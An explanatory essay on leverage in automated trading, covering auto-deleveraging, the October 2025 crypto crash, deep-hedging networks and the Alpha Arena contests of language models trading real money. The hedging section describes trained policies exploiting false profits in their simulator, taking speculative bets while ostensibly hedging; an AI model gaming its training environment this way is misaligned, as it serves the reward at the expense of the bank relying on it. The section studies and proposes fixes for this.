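Simulators may omit automatic deleveraging more often than any other rule. Under this rule, an exchange closes the profitable positions of traders who have done nothing wrong. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the first formal model of it.

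Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 and buys $10,000 of futures on a coin. The exchange plans to liquidate the position after a fall of 9%, while $100 is left. But the price drops by 12% before the exchange can sell, and the account ends $200 below zero. Someone must absorb that $200, because every gain on a futures contract is another trader's loss. The exchange first uses its insurance fund. If many accounts fail at once and the fund runs out, the traders on the winning side absorb the rest.

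It closes a winner's position at the price at which the failed account's balance reached zero, here 10% below the starting price. A short seller who could have bought back at 12% below gives up $200, which equals the missing amount. The short seller keeps the rest of the profit and all of the collateral, but no longer has the position.

Exchanges that together handle well over 95% of perpetual futures volume choose which traders' positions to close first by multiplying profit by leverage, a formula BitMEX introduced in 2016. A few venues instead spread the loss proportionally across all profitable traders, which Chitra argues is the fairest method. He also proves that no method can fully protect the exchange's solvency, its revenue and fairness to traders at the same time.

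This rule can break a hedge. Suppose an agent with $10,000 holds $20,000 of Bitcoin and is short $20,000 of smaller coins. All prices fall by 20%, so the gain on the short position offsets the loss on the Bitcoin. The exchange then closes the short position. The agent still has close to $10,000 of equity, but its remaining $16,000 of Bitcoin is unhedged. If prices fall by another 20%, it loses $3,200, about a third of its equity, whereas the hedged portfolio would have lost nothing.

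Liquidation risk also depends on how the venue holds collateral. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) distinguishes isolated margin, where each position has its own collateral, from cross-margin, where all positions share it. Under isolated margin, the exchange could liquidate the losing half of a hedge while the other half is in profit. Under cross-margin, the profit offsets the loss, but one very bad position can cause the whole account to be liquidated.

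### 10 October 2025

All of these mechanisms mattered on 10 October 2025, when a new US tariff threat against China set off a sudden sell-off. Exchanges liquidated about $19 billion of leveraged crypto positions, the most ever in a single day, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). Prices were recovering by the following Monday (Weiss, 2025, *Crypto markets rebound after $19 billion wipeout leaves traders reeling*), but traders who had lost their positions didn't share in the rebound.

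According to a Binance statement in Deep News' *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025), the worst of the turmoil lasted from 20:50 to 22:00 UTC, with prices lowest at about 21:20. An agent that trades at 20:00 and then at midnight could not have acted during that period. Suppose it was long at 2x leverage, and its coin fell 60% before recovering to 20% below the starting price by midnight. A simulator that uses only the prices at each step would record a 40% loss. A real exchange would have closed the position after the coin fell about 50%, leaving almost nothing.

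Binance says that brief delays in transfers between accounts and withdrawals from its savings products kept some customers from adding margin in time. Some tokens used as collateral also fell far below their usual value on the exchange, including USDe, which is meant to be worth one dollar, and two tokens backed by Solana and Ether. Binance paid about $283 million to customers who were liquidated because they had used these three tokens as collateral. Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports that days later the exchange announced another $300 million for liquidated customers and $100 million in cheap loans for institutions. An agent whose simulator treats collateral as cash would not learn that collateral can lose value.

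There is still disagreement over how much Binance's faults deepened the crash. According to AMBCrypto, Binance acknowledges technical problems after 21:18 but says that its core trading systems kept working and that about 75% of industry-wide liquidations came before the tokens lost their value at 21:36. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, called the accusation that Binance caused the crash "far-fetched".

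The assumption of instant execution also failed. The data company Kaiko found that the order book emptied as market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, stepped back. Its *When October Surprise Meets Crypto Liquidity Drought* (2025) puts the fall in the market's total value at more than $500 billion. On Binance's spot market, some coins had so few buyers that sell orders matched bids customers had placed years before, some as early as 2019. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) names ATOM as one of these coins. Binance says its futures liquidations use a reference price that filters out such trades.

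In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, the law firm Seward & Kissel warns that a stop-loss order may not work in such a market because there may be nobody to sell to. Habibnia and Soltanzadeh's agent can cut its positions at every step, but a plan to do so after a loss may fail for the same reason.

The best record of automatic deleveraging that day comes from Hyperliquid, an exchange whose accounts are public. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from 21:16 to 21:27 UTC, when the exchange liquidated $2.1 billion of positions. It counts about 16 rounds of deleveraging, while Chitra's earlier paper, which defines a round differently, counts more than 40. Both papers estimate that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $52 million more profit from winning traders than it needed to cover the losses. A better rule for choosing how much to take in each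 round would have reduced the excess to about $3 million.

Short sellers were among the winners, and a simulator that replayed only that evening's prices would credit them with the whole fall.

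## A hedging policy that exploited its own simulator

A simulator can also contain profits that no real market offers. One well-documented case comes from hedging. A hedge is meant to reduce a risk the bank already has, so a large extra bet is a clear sign that something has gone wrong.

### Options and the leverage inside them

An option gives its buyer the right to trade an asset at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. A call is a right to buy and a put is a right to sell. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a three-month call with a strike of 100 costs 3.16. The call pays 10 if the index ends at 110 and nothing if it ends at or below 100.

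When the index rises by one point, this call gains roughly half a point, a ratio that traders call its delta. A 1% rise in the index therefore raises the value of the call by about 16%. The buyer has leverage of about 16 without a loan, and no lender can force a sale, because the buyer can't lose more than the 3.16 already paid. The seller's loss has no limit. If the index ends at 130, the seller pays 30 on an option sold for 3.16.

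Banks sell options to clients and usually don't want the market risk that comes with them. The standard way to remove it is delta hedging, in which the bank holds delta units of the index for each call sold and adjusts the holding as delta changes. In the Black-Scholes model, where volatility is constant and trading is continuous and free, this offsets the option exactly. Real traders adjust at intervals, pay transaction costs and face changing volatility.

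### Replacing the formula with a network

Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, trained neural networks to choose the holdings instead. On each trading date a network receives market information and the current holdings, and outputs new ones. The simulator generates price paths up to the date the option expires, and on each path

profit = price received for the option − payout + trading gains − trading costs

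Training adjusts the networks to minimise a risk measure of this profit, such as CVaR, over many paths. The algorithm can calculate directly how a small change in each network parameter would affect the result, so it doesn't need PPO's trial and error. The calculation includes trading costs and position limits without simplifying them.

In the test, the networks hedged options for 30 trading days using a stock and a variance swap, a contract whose value depends on how much the stock's price moves. Prices came from the Heston model, in which volatility varies randomly. When trading costs were included, the networks did better than the hedge derived from the standard model.

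The simulated prices in this test had no average gain, so the networks could improve their results only by hedging better. Buehler, Gonon and their co-authors had already noted that if some trade makes money on average, the best position may be infinite. In most simulated markets, they wrote, selling options is such a trade, despite occasional drastic losses.

### A profit that exists only in the simulator

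Three years later, two of the same researchers returned to the problem with new colleagues. Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Hedging: Learning to Remove the Drift*, were using simulators trained on historical prices. The S&P 500 had risen over the previous ten years, so a policy trained on that history would learn that buying the index and selling puts is profitable. They showed that, with no trading costs and an exponential reward, the trained position splits into two parts:

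position = true hedge + profit-seeking position

The profit-seeking part doesn't depend on the option. It is the position that the policy would take if it had nothing to hedge.

Suppose the index stands at 100 and the simulator has only two equally likely outcomes for the next month, a rise of 4.5 points or a fall of 3.5. The average gain is 0.5 points, or about 6% a year. A bank sells a one-month call with a strike of 100 for 1.97 points. If it holds 0.56 units of the index, it breaks even either way. After a rise, the holding gains 2.53, which together with the 1.97 from the sale covers the payout of 4.5. After a fall, the call pays nothing, and the 1.97 covers the loss on the holding.

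Now let a policy choose the holding by maximising the average of −exp(−profit/100), a standard reward that penalises losses more than it values equal gains. The 100 sets the tolerance for risk, which is about that of a Kelly investor with 100 points of equity. The best holding is 3.70 units, of which 0.56 is the hedge. The other 3.14 units are

100 × ln(4.5/3.5) / 8

where 8 is the gap between the two outcomes. Nothing in this expression refers to the call.

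In the simulator, the extra units earn 1.57 points a month on average, nearly the price of the call. After a fall they lose 11 points, more than five times what the bank received. If the true chance of a rise is 43.75% instead of 50%, they earn nothing on average and the bank still bears the losses. Distinguishing a 43.75% chance from a 50% chance at two standard errors would take about 21 years of data. Even a gain of 0.1 points a month, or 1.2% a year, leads the policy to hold 0.63 extra units, more than the hedge itself.

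Inconsistent option prices are more dangerous. Suppose the simulator offers the same call for 1.90 instead of 1.97. Buying it and shorting 0.56 units of the index earns 0.07 points whether the index rises or falls. Each additional call adds reward without adding risk, so the policy keeps buying until it reaches a position limit, if there is one. Buehler, Murray and colleagues proved that no finite position is optimal when a simulator contains a riskless profit. Their simulator for the Euro Stoxx 50 represents option prices in a form that rules out riskless profits from trading options against each other. But a nearly riskless profit can also lead to an oversized position. If the same trade earned 0.07 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the policy would still buy about 28 calls to hedge one.

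### How far a trained policy strays

François, Gauthier and colleagues measured the effect in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* (2024), using a simulator fitted to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020. The simulated index rose by about 0.06% a day, or 15% a year. They trained networks to hedge the three-month call described above, which cost 3.16, and compared the networks' positions with those of delta hedging.

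They used CVaR as the risk measure and varied its level. Lowering the level adds more ordinary outcomes to the average. At 1%, the average includes almost all outcomes, so gains count nearly as much as losses.

| CVaR level | Share of variation in positions explained by delta hedging | Average profit from the difference between the two strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 1.37 |
| 50% | 0.3% | 1.37 |
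| 85% | 77% | −0.04 |
| 95% | 81% | −0.37 |

At levels of 50% and below, the policy essentially stopped hedging. Its extra profit averaged 43% of the option price, with a small chance of very large losses. François and colleagues had capped borrowing at 100 points, which allows a holding of just over one unit of the index. The average profit barely changed between the 1% and 50% levels, so the policy was probably at that cap throughout.

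A cap on position size matters because CVaR scales with the position. If a bet improves CVaR, doubling it doubles the improvement, so without a cap, training keeps increasing the bet.

François and colleagues conclude that a suitable risk measure prevents the speculation. In their simulator, levels of 85% and above did so, giving positions close to delta hedging and slightly lower risk. But a simulator with a stronger upward trend or mispriced options could make a bet attractive even at 95%.

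*Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) found no such problem in a policy that hedges a straddle (a call and a put with the same strike). The difference between the learned strategy and a standard hedge had positive risk under every measure the paper tried, so by that standard it was not a profitable bet. But this test is too lenient to settle the question. In the 2024 experiment, the difference at the 50% level also had positive risk, 0.07, even though that policy was plainly speculating, so a developer should look at the positions as well.

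### Removing the profit

Buehler, Murray and colleagues repaired the simulator by changing how much each path counts. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the simulated paths with nothing to hedge. This finds the most rewarding bet, which is 3.14 units in the example.
2. Weight each path by exp(−gain/100), where the gain is what the bet earned on that path, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1. The rise now has a weight of 43.75% and the fall 56.25%, so the average move is zero.
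3. Train the hedging policy on the weighted paths. In the example, it now holds 0.56 units.

With trading costs, a small average profit may remain, but never more than it costs to collect.

For the Euro Stoxx 50, they simulated 100,000 paths of 30 days, with trading costs of 0.1%. After reweighting, the average gain on every call and put in their grid was within the trading cost. They then trained a new policy on the reweighted market, with nothing to hedge and trading costs doubled, and its gains clustered tightly around zero. Doubling the costs made this check lenient, because it made any leftover profit harder to collect.

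In another simulator, they hedged a digital option, which pays a fixed amount if the index ends above the strike. They trained one policy on the original paths and one on the reweighted paths. The policy trained on the original paths had a wider range of profits and losses. When they subtracted the profit-seeking position from it, the two policies' profit and loss distributions matched, as the formula predicts.

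They also tilted the path weights slightly against the original policy, to mimic a future in which the trend disappeared. The original policy performed much worse, while the reweighted policy's results hardly changed. Since they chose the tilt to hurt a policy that relies on the trend, the experiment shows how fragile the original policy is, but not how likely such a loss would be. The evidence comes from simulations, not from actual bank losses.

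### What the repair costs

Reweighting removes real opportunities along with false ones. Shares have historically returned more than cash, and option sellers have on average earned a premium for bearing volatility risk. A policy trained on the reweighted paths can't learn to earn either return. A bank that wants these profits can pursue them in a separate strategy, where it sets the size and the loss limit itself and a risk manager can see the bet.

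Reweighting the simulated paths also corrects only average returns. If the simulator understates volatility, the reweighted paths will probably understate it too, and no weights can add a crash that none of the paths contains.

In *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026) avoided the reweighting by starting from a simulator in which trading earns no profit on average. Their PPO agent hedges with the index and a longer-dated option, and can improve its reward only by reducing variance or costs. They ran it on real S&P 500 options from 2019 to 2022. Its profits and losses varied less than those of the hedge practitioners use with the same two instruments, at similar trading costs. Most of the advantage came in volatile periods.

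The agent also held more of the hedging option than the practitioners' rule prescribes. Colombi and colleagues traced this to the Heston model that generated the training data, which also gives a larger hedge than the rule. So even when there is no average profit to exploit, the policy learns the simulator's assumptions about volatility. Those assumptions seem to have helped in these four years.

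### Training against an adversary

Much recent work tries to make hedging policies robust to simulator errors in general. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) lists several approaches, including perturbing the simulator or its paths and training on the batches of paths with the worst losses.

He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, first showed that small shifts in simulated price paths can greatly increase a standard policy's hedging loss. Their algorithm shifts the paths in whatever direction increases the loss most, within a budget that limits the size of the shifts. The loss rose from 1.93 to 2.45 with a budget of 0.1, and to 8.07 with a budget of 0.5.

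They then trained policies on both the original and the shifted paths, recomputing the shifts as the policy changed. With 5,000 training paths, this reduced the average loss on new paths by 54%, from 6.21 to 2.86. With 100,000 paths, the two kinds of policy performed almost equally well. Much of the benefit therefore came from preventing the network from memorising a small sample.

He and colleagues also fitted simulators to share prices up to 8 March 2020 and tested the policies on the real prices that followed, during the pandemic crash. With share prices rescaled to start at 10, the standard policy lost 2.26 on Apple and 4.34 on Microsoft, while the adversarially trained policy lost 0.58 and 0.56. The adversarially trained policy did better on all five companies tested. When they instead varied the simulator's parameters at random during training, adding the adversary helped on only three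 of the five. The main test provides little evidence because it covers one price path per company, all from the same crash.

Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, let the adversary both shift paths and give more weight to those with high losses. They trained on the early periods of a simulated market whose average return and long-run volatility changed steadily, then tested on the last periods. The combined method reduced CVaR in the final period by 19.2%. In simulators fitted to real prices of five companies, it lowered risk in six of ten comparisons and made no difference in three.

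Adversarial training can shrink a speculative position without removing it. In the two-outcome example, an adversary that can lower the final index by 0.5 points removes the average gain, so the 3.14 extra units disappear. If it can lower the index by only 0.2 points, 1.88 extra units remain. The right budget, meaning how far the adversary can move the index, therefore depends on how wrong the simulator is, which the developer doesn't know. Schneider and colleagues chose their budgets using validation data, and He and colleagues list sensitivity to the budget as a limitation. Both teams judge their policies mainly by hedging losses, which could fall because of a better hedge or a smaller speculative position.

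### When the agent is free to choose its weights

The same mixture of hedge and bet appears outside options trading. In *Enhancing Financial Algorithms for Pairs Trading using Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Petre-Luca (2026) trained PPO agents on pairs of similar shares, such as Visa and Mastercard. Pairs traders buy the share that looks cheap and short the one that looks expensive, so that market-wide moves cancel out.

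One agent had to hold the two shares in a fixed hedged ratio and chose only the direction and size of the position, while the other chose each share's weight freely. Neither could borrow. In the simulator, the two shares followed a common trend with a drift, fitted to past prices.

In tests on real prices from 2020 to 2023, the free agent mostly bought both shares. On Visa and Mastercard without trading costs, it returned 11% a year, the same as holding both. Petre-Luca also saw some pairs trading, since the agent sometimes moved the two weights in opposite directions while staying long overall. Someone looking only at the return could not have told the two sources of profit apart.

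The fixed ratio removed the bet on the market, but the constrained agent still kept about 80% of its capital invested, even when there was no gap between the shares to exploit. With costs of 0.1% per trade, its Sharpe ratio on Visa and Mastercard was −0.36, compared with 0.11 for a simple rule that trades only when the gap is unusually wide. The free agent, trained with the same costs, held mostly cash and scored 0.36. These results come from two main pairs and four random seeds, so the ranking could easily change.

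### Testing a policy where there is no profit to be made

These cases suggest testing any trading policy by training it in a market where no strategy has an expected profit, with nothing to hedge. If trading costs money and the reward penalises risk, the policy should hold no position. For a hedging policy, the developer can also train a second copy on the original simulator and compare positions. In the two-outcome example, the copies hold 3.70 and 0.56 units, and the difference is the bet on the simulator's trend.

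Developers of portfolio agents often have only one price history, but they can make a no-profit version of it by flipping the sign of all assets' returns on randomly chosen days. This keeps the volatility and correlations but removes any real link between today's indicators and tomorrow's direction. An agent rewarded for raw profit and trained on one such history would still take its maximum position, which would reveal the problem with its reward before it trades real money. Repeating the test on many flipped histories shows how often this happens.

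The test can also expose errors in the account rules. Suppose a simulator ends the run when equity reaches zero and forgives any remaining debt. An account with $100 and a leverage of 5 gains $150 if the price rises 30% but loses only $100 if it falls 30%. If both moves are equally likely, the average gain is $25, even though the price has no trend. A policy trained in that simulator would learn to exploit the debt rule, and reweighting the price paths alone would miss the resulting profit because it comes from the forgiven debt.

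A policy can pass the test and still be dangerous. The test doesn't cover volatility that doubles after training, and flipping signs turns about half of the crashes in the data into rallies. It measures how much of the position depends on a profit in the original simulator, but not whether that profit is real.

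## Language models trading real money with leverage

Letting a trading system trade a small amount of money is one way to test whether its profits are real. Nof1, an American AI research company, did this in public in October 2025 with a contest called Alpha Arena. It gave six general language models $10,000 each to trade crypto futures for 17 days and let them choose their own leverage. Two made money and four lost heavily, with the worst losing about 63%.

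A language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict text, and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Nof1 did not train the six models on trading profits, so they were not subject to the push towards maximum leverage that a profit reward creates. They relied on what they had learned about trading in their general training and on Nof1's written instructions. But each model still decided how much to borrow, and nobody had checked whether it chose position sizes well.

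### How the contest worked

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes an experiment in which six language models traded perpetual futures on the Hyperliquid exchange without human intervention. From 18 October to 3 November 2025, they traded contracts on Bitcoin, Ether, Solana, BNB, Dogecoin and XRP. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4, and the Chinese models were Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1.

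Every two to three minutes, a program sent each model the same instructions and market data (prices, volumes and technical indicators, but no news), along with the state of its own account. The model could buy, sell short, hold or close. For a new position, it also gave a quantity, a leverage setting, a profit target, a stop-loss and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The leverage limit was 20 times, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). The models could not change a position's size after opening it, and they had no record of their earlier decisions.

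The models' use of leverage came partly from their instructions. In trial runs, they had traded so often, for such small gains, that fees dominated the results. Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger positions, introduced leverage, and tied position size to the model's confidence score. But in the same trials, the scores seemed unrelated to trading results. Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest. Position size therefore depended partly on a score that seemed uninformative, much as it does when an investor applies Kelly's formula to the average return from ten lucky years.

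On 19 October, Claude's account was worth $10,259 and already held $12,387 of XRP. In a trade that Nof1 published in full, Claude then bought 0.62 Bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000, with a leverage setting of 20. The setting determines only how much collateral the exchange locks up, in this case a twentieth of the position. The account's leverage was 7.7, because the two positions together were worth 7.7 times as much as the account.

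Claude put the stop-loss 1.5% below the purchase price and the target 2.8% above it. It stood to lose about $1,030 or gain about $1,840, and gave its confidence as 0.72. If the price had no trend, the chance of reaching the target before the stop would be 36%, and the trade would break even on average before fees. If 0.72 were the probability of success, the Kelly criterion would put 56% of the account at risk. Claude risked 10%, which was cautious given its stated confidence but too much if it had no edge. Bitcoin reached the target within 16 hours, so this trade made money.

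### The final balances

The balances in the first column are calculated from each model's profit or loss, as reported in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* came from Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder.

| Model | Protos | ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
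| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |
| All six | $43,171 (−28%) | $42,298 (−30%) |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that the organisers announced a 22.3% gain for Qwen and a loss of more than 62% for GPT-5, which matches the Protos figures. The other figures may have been recorded at a different time, when some positions were still open.

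Holding the coins without debt would have been much safer. Bitcoin was at $107,983 in the data the models received on 19 October and near $110,000 on 31 October, according to Fortune (2025). Ether fell from $3,965 to about $3,900. These prices leave out the last three days, but even if both coins had then fallen by 10%, the holder would have lost far less than any of the four losing models.

The two winners also came close to large losses. Protos reports that both had more than doubled their money on 27 October. DeepSeek was more than $13,000 ahead at one point, according to ForkLog, so it finished more than 54% below its peak. Qwen finished at least 39% below its peak.

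### What drove the losses

Qwen paid $1,654 in fees and Gemini paid $1,331, or 17% and 13% of their starting money. But Gemini's fees made up less than a quarter of its loss, and Claude lost at least 31% with only 38 trades.

The fees also give an estimate of position size. Sina counts 43 trades for Qwen and 238 for Gemini, or about $38 and $6 in fees per trade. At Hyperliquid's standard fee for market orders, 0.045% each way, the average position would have been about $43,000 for Qwen and $6,000 for Gemini. The Qwen estimate fits Blockworks' report that the model's only open trade at one point in the contest was a $42,720 long position in Ether. Qwen won the contest with 43 trades, using positions about seven times the size of Gemini's, so its result depended on very few decisions.

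The direction of the models' trades also affected their results. Gemini was short on every coin early in the contest, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws*, so it lost money whenever the market rallied. Claude almost never sold short, which left it exposed when prices fell. The published figures don't fully show how much of each loss came from direction, position size or fees.

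Only 25 to 30% of each model's trades made money. At that rate, a model breaks even before fees if its average gain on winning trades is 2.3 to 3 times its average loss on losing ones.

Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, tested whether luck could explain the results by simulating accounts that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the simulations produced a profit like the best model's around 27 October. If one account has a 10% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one of six independent accounts does is 47%. By the end, none of the models had done better than random trading.

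The growth formula leads to the same conclusion. If an account with no edge keeps a position of four times its equity in a coin with 70% annual volatility, it will end 17 days between a 54% loss and a 52% gain about two thirds of the time. In each published set, four of the six balances fall inside that range and two fall just below it, which is about what chance would produce.

### The same models under different instructions

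Season 1.5 ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025 and is more informative, because each model traded the same assets on the same dates under four sets of instructions. There were now eight models, including newer versions of GPT and Gemini, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and an unnamed model that turned out to be Grok 4.20. They traded contracts that track large US technology shares and the Nasdaq-100 index. Each model had a separate $10,000 account for each set of instructions, $320,000 in all.

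ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes the tournament's modes. New Baseline added news and a memory of past decisions. In Monk Mode, the models were told to preserve capital. Situational Awareness showed each model its rivals' results. Max Leverage required high leverage on every trade. Lu's *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* gives the required leverage as 20 times for the index and 10 times for single shares.

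Only six of the 32 accounts finished in profit, and the 32 together lost about a third of their money, according to a Bloomberg article in ThinkAdvisor (2026). Four of the six profitable accounts belonged to Grok 4.20, which made money in all four modes. Sina reported that it gained 34.59% in Situational Awareness, and Aigazine reported gains of 3.66% in Monk Mode, 1.93% in Max Leverage and 0.48% in New Baseline. The S&P 500 rose by about 3% over roughly the same two weeks.

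Lu, a student, collected results for seven of the models in two modes. The data run to 12 December, nine days past the official end.

| Model | Profit or loss, New Baseline | Profit or loss, Monk Mode | Average leverage, New Baseline | Average leverage, Monk Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +$48 | +$366 | 9.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | −$1,252 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | −$4,137 | −$679 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
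| DeepSeek v3.1 | −$5,053 | +$730 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | −$1,915 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Kimi K2 | −$5,765 | −$1,045 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | −$1,094 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

All seven did better when told to preserve capital. The average loss fell from 41% to 7%, but average leverage fell only from 8.8 to 8.1. The leverage figures are probably the settings chosen for individual trades, which cap a position's size but don't determine it. The accounts most likely lost less because they held smaller positions or held them for less time.

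Average fees also fell, from $1,508 to $942 per account, although DeepSeek's rose. In New Baseline, fees made up 37% of the seven models' combined loss. In Monk Mode, fees were larger than the combined loss, so the trades made a small profit before fees.

The cautious instructions did not necessarily improve the models' judgment, since smaller bets reduce losses when most bets lose and would also reduce gains when most bets win. Still, the comparison shows that a few sentences of instruction can change a model's result by tens of percentage points, which is more than the difference between most of the models.

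Nobody seems to have published a complete set of final balances for Max Leverage. On the first day, ForkLog found Gemini up $1,743 and DeepSeek down more than $1,000. If the 32 accounts lost about a third overall, the totals for the other two modes imply that accounts in Max Leverage and Situational Awareness lost between a quarter and a half of their money on average. Max Leverage may have changed less than Nof1 intended, since the average leverage the models chose in New Baseline was already close to the 10 that Max Leverage imposed on shares.

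### Other live trials in 2026

Nof1 had not started season 2 of its trading contest by late November 2026, according to Sina. The company plans to let the models search the web, reason for longer and take several steps before each trade. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 such contests. At least one model made money in each, but the median model made money in only two, ThinkAdvisor reports.

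*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), contains the largest record of language models choosing leverage. From June to August 2026, their company ran more than 500 agents that users had set up to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. Most traded simulated money at live prices, and a few traded real money.

Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by the coin's recent volatility. The most volatile group was 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest, but the median leverage setting was 5 in every group. The agents also took larger positions in more volatile coins, with a median of $5,000 in the most volatile group and $3,500 in the calmest. Under the growth formula, if the expected return is the same, the position in a coin 5.7 times as volatile should be about 1/32 the size. The exchange liquidated 0.7% of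 positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile.

Only 205 positions ended in liquidation, but they caused 74% of the gross losses. Agents that followed price trends and had the highest trading-frequency setting accounted for 128 of the liquidations but only 11% of all positions. Users had chosen those settings before the agents made any trades.

Barton and colleagues also required the agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation, but this did not lead them to take smaller positions. Agents that stated the distance had a liquidation rate of 5.8%, compared with 1.2% for those that didn't, probably because the agents that stated it were the ones taking aggressive positions. A model may describe the risk correctly without using that information to set the position size. Attaching an automatic stop-loss at 2% and a profit target at 4% worked better, improving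 the average result by 0.39% of the position. About 60% of that improvement came from avoiding liquidations, but the agents were still not profitable overall.

These results are probably too favourable to the agents. The simulated accounts paid no funding fees and traded without moving prices, and their maintenance margin was so low that liquidation came about twice as late as on the real exchange.

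The models in Alpha Arena date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, but there is little sign so far that better general ability helps in trading. In June 2026 Barton and colleagues gave three newer models, including Claude Fable 5, the same 416 recorded situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran 91 stock-trading simulations with six models and found no significant return beyond what market and style exposure explained. The agents did follow rules reliably. A single instruction about holding cash cut the share of one agent's account held in stocks by 30 percentage points.

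### What a small live trial can show

Language models need live trials more than other trading systems do. A model trained on text about the crash of March 2020 can't be tested fairly on prices from that month, because it may have memorized what happened next. A live trial avoids this problem because its prices come after the model's training.

Live trading also replaces assumed costs with actual ones. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) closely examined 80 studies of trading agents, of which only 47 reported transaction costs. Many backtests assume that every order is filled in full at the closing price, and *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) shows that changing this assumption can change how strategies rank. The largest change came in a short, volatile test with two assets.

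A trial of a few weeks can expose faults in the software around the model. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though the instructions explained the ordering. In the fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without their automatic stop-loss during one 48-hour period. A backtest that assumes the stop-loss is always in place would not reveal this.

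An agent's position-sizing habits also become clear quickly because it makes many sizing decisions. A developer can see within days that an agent picks the same leverage for calm and volatile coins, and can correct this before giving the agent more money.

Skill takes much longer to measure. Over 17 days, an annualised Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 4.6, so an account with a true ratio of 2, which is excellent, would be hard to distinguish from one with no skill. Reaching two standard errors above zero would take a year for a true ratio of 2 and four years for a true ratio of 1, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

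Running one account per model makes the problem worse. In Wang's simulations, changing only the random seed moved a model's final result by an average of 5.2 percentage points. Barton and colleagues ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, and in one pair the first lost $88 while the second gained $21. A contest that ran 20 copies of each model would measure this variation, though all the copies would still face the same market.

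A short trial also tests the agent only in the market conditions that occur during it. Alpha Arena's first season began eight days after the crash of 10 October 2025, so no account went through a day like that one, when order books emptied and the exchange closed profitable positions. And a $10,000 account is too small to show how the agent's orders would move prices if it managed millions.

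## When many leveraged funds hold the same positions

When a fund with billions of dollars sells, it lowers prices, and every other holder of the same assets takes a loss. If the other holders have borrowed, they may have to sell too, which lowers prices further. A policy can therefore lose money on a sound position because too many other leveraged investors hold it.

### How one fund's loss becomes the next fund's loss

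Suppose a fund has $100 million of equity and a leverage of 5, so it holds $500 million of shares. Prices fall by 2%. The fund loses $10 million, and its leverage rises to 490/90, or 5.4. To get back to 5 it must cut its holdings to $450 million, which means selling $40 million. In general, a fund that restores a leverage of L after a loss has to sell

sale = (L − 1) × loss

Suppose ten such funds hold the same shares, and every $400 million of selling lowers the price by 1%. The ten funds together sell $400 million, so the price falls by another 1%. Each fund then loses a further $4.5 million and sells $18 million more, which lowers the price by another 0.45%. This continues until the sales become negligible. By then the price has fallen by 3.7% in total, and each fund has lost 18% of its equity instead of 10%.

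The table repeats the calculation for three levels of leverage. In every case, each fund starts with $100 million of equity and prices first fall by 2%.

| Leverage | Loss of equity from the first fall | Final loss, one fund alone | Final loss, ten identical funds | Final price fall, ten funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 10% | 10.5% | 18% | 3.7% |
| 8 | 16% | 18% | 74% | 14% |

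At a leverage of 8, the second round of selling is larger than the first. Whether this happens depends on a feedback ratio, which is the extra price fall that the funds' sales cause for each 1% that prices have already fallen:

f = L × (L − 1) × (total equity of the funds) × (price fall per dollar sold)

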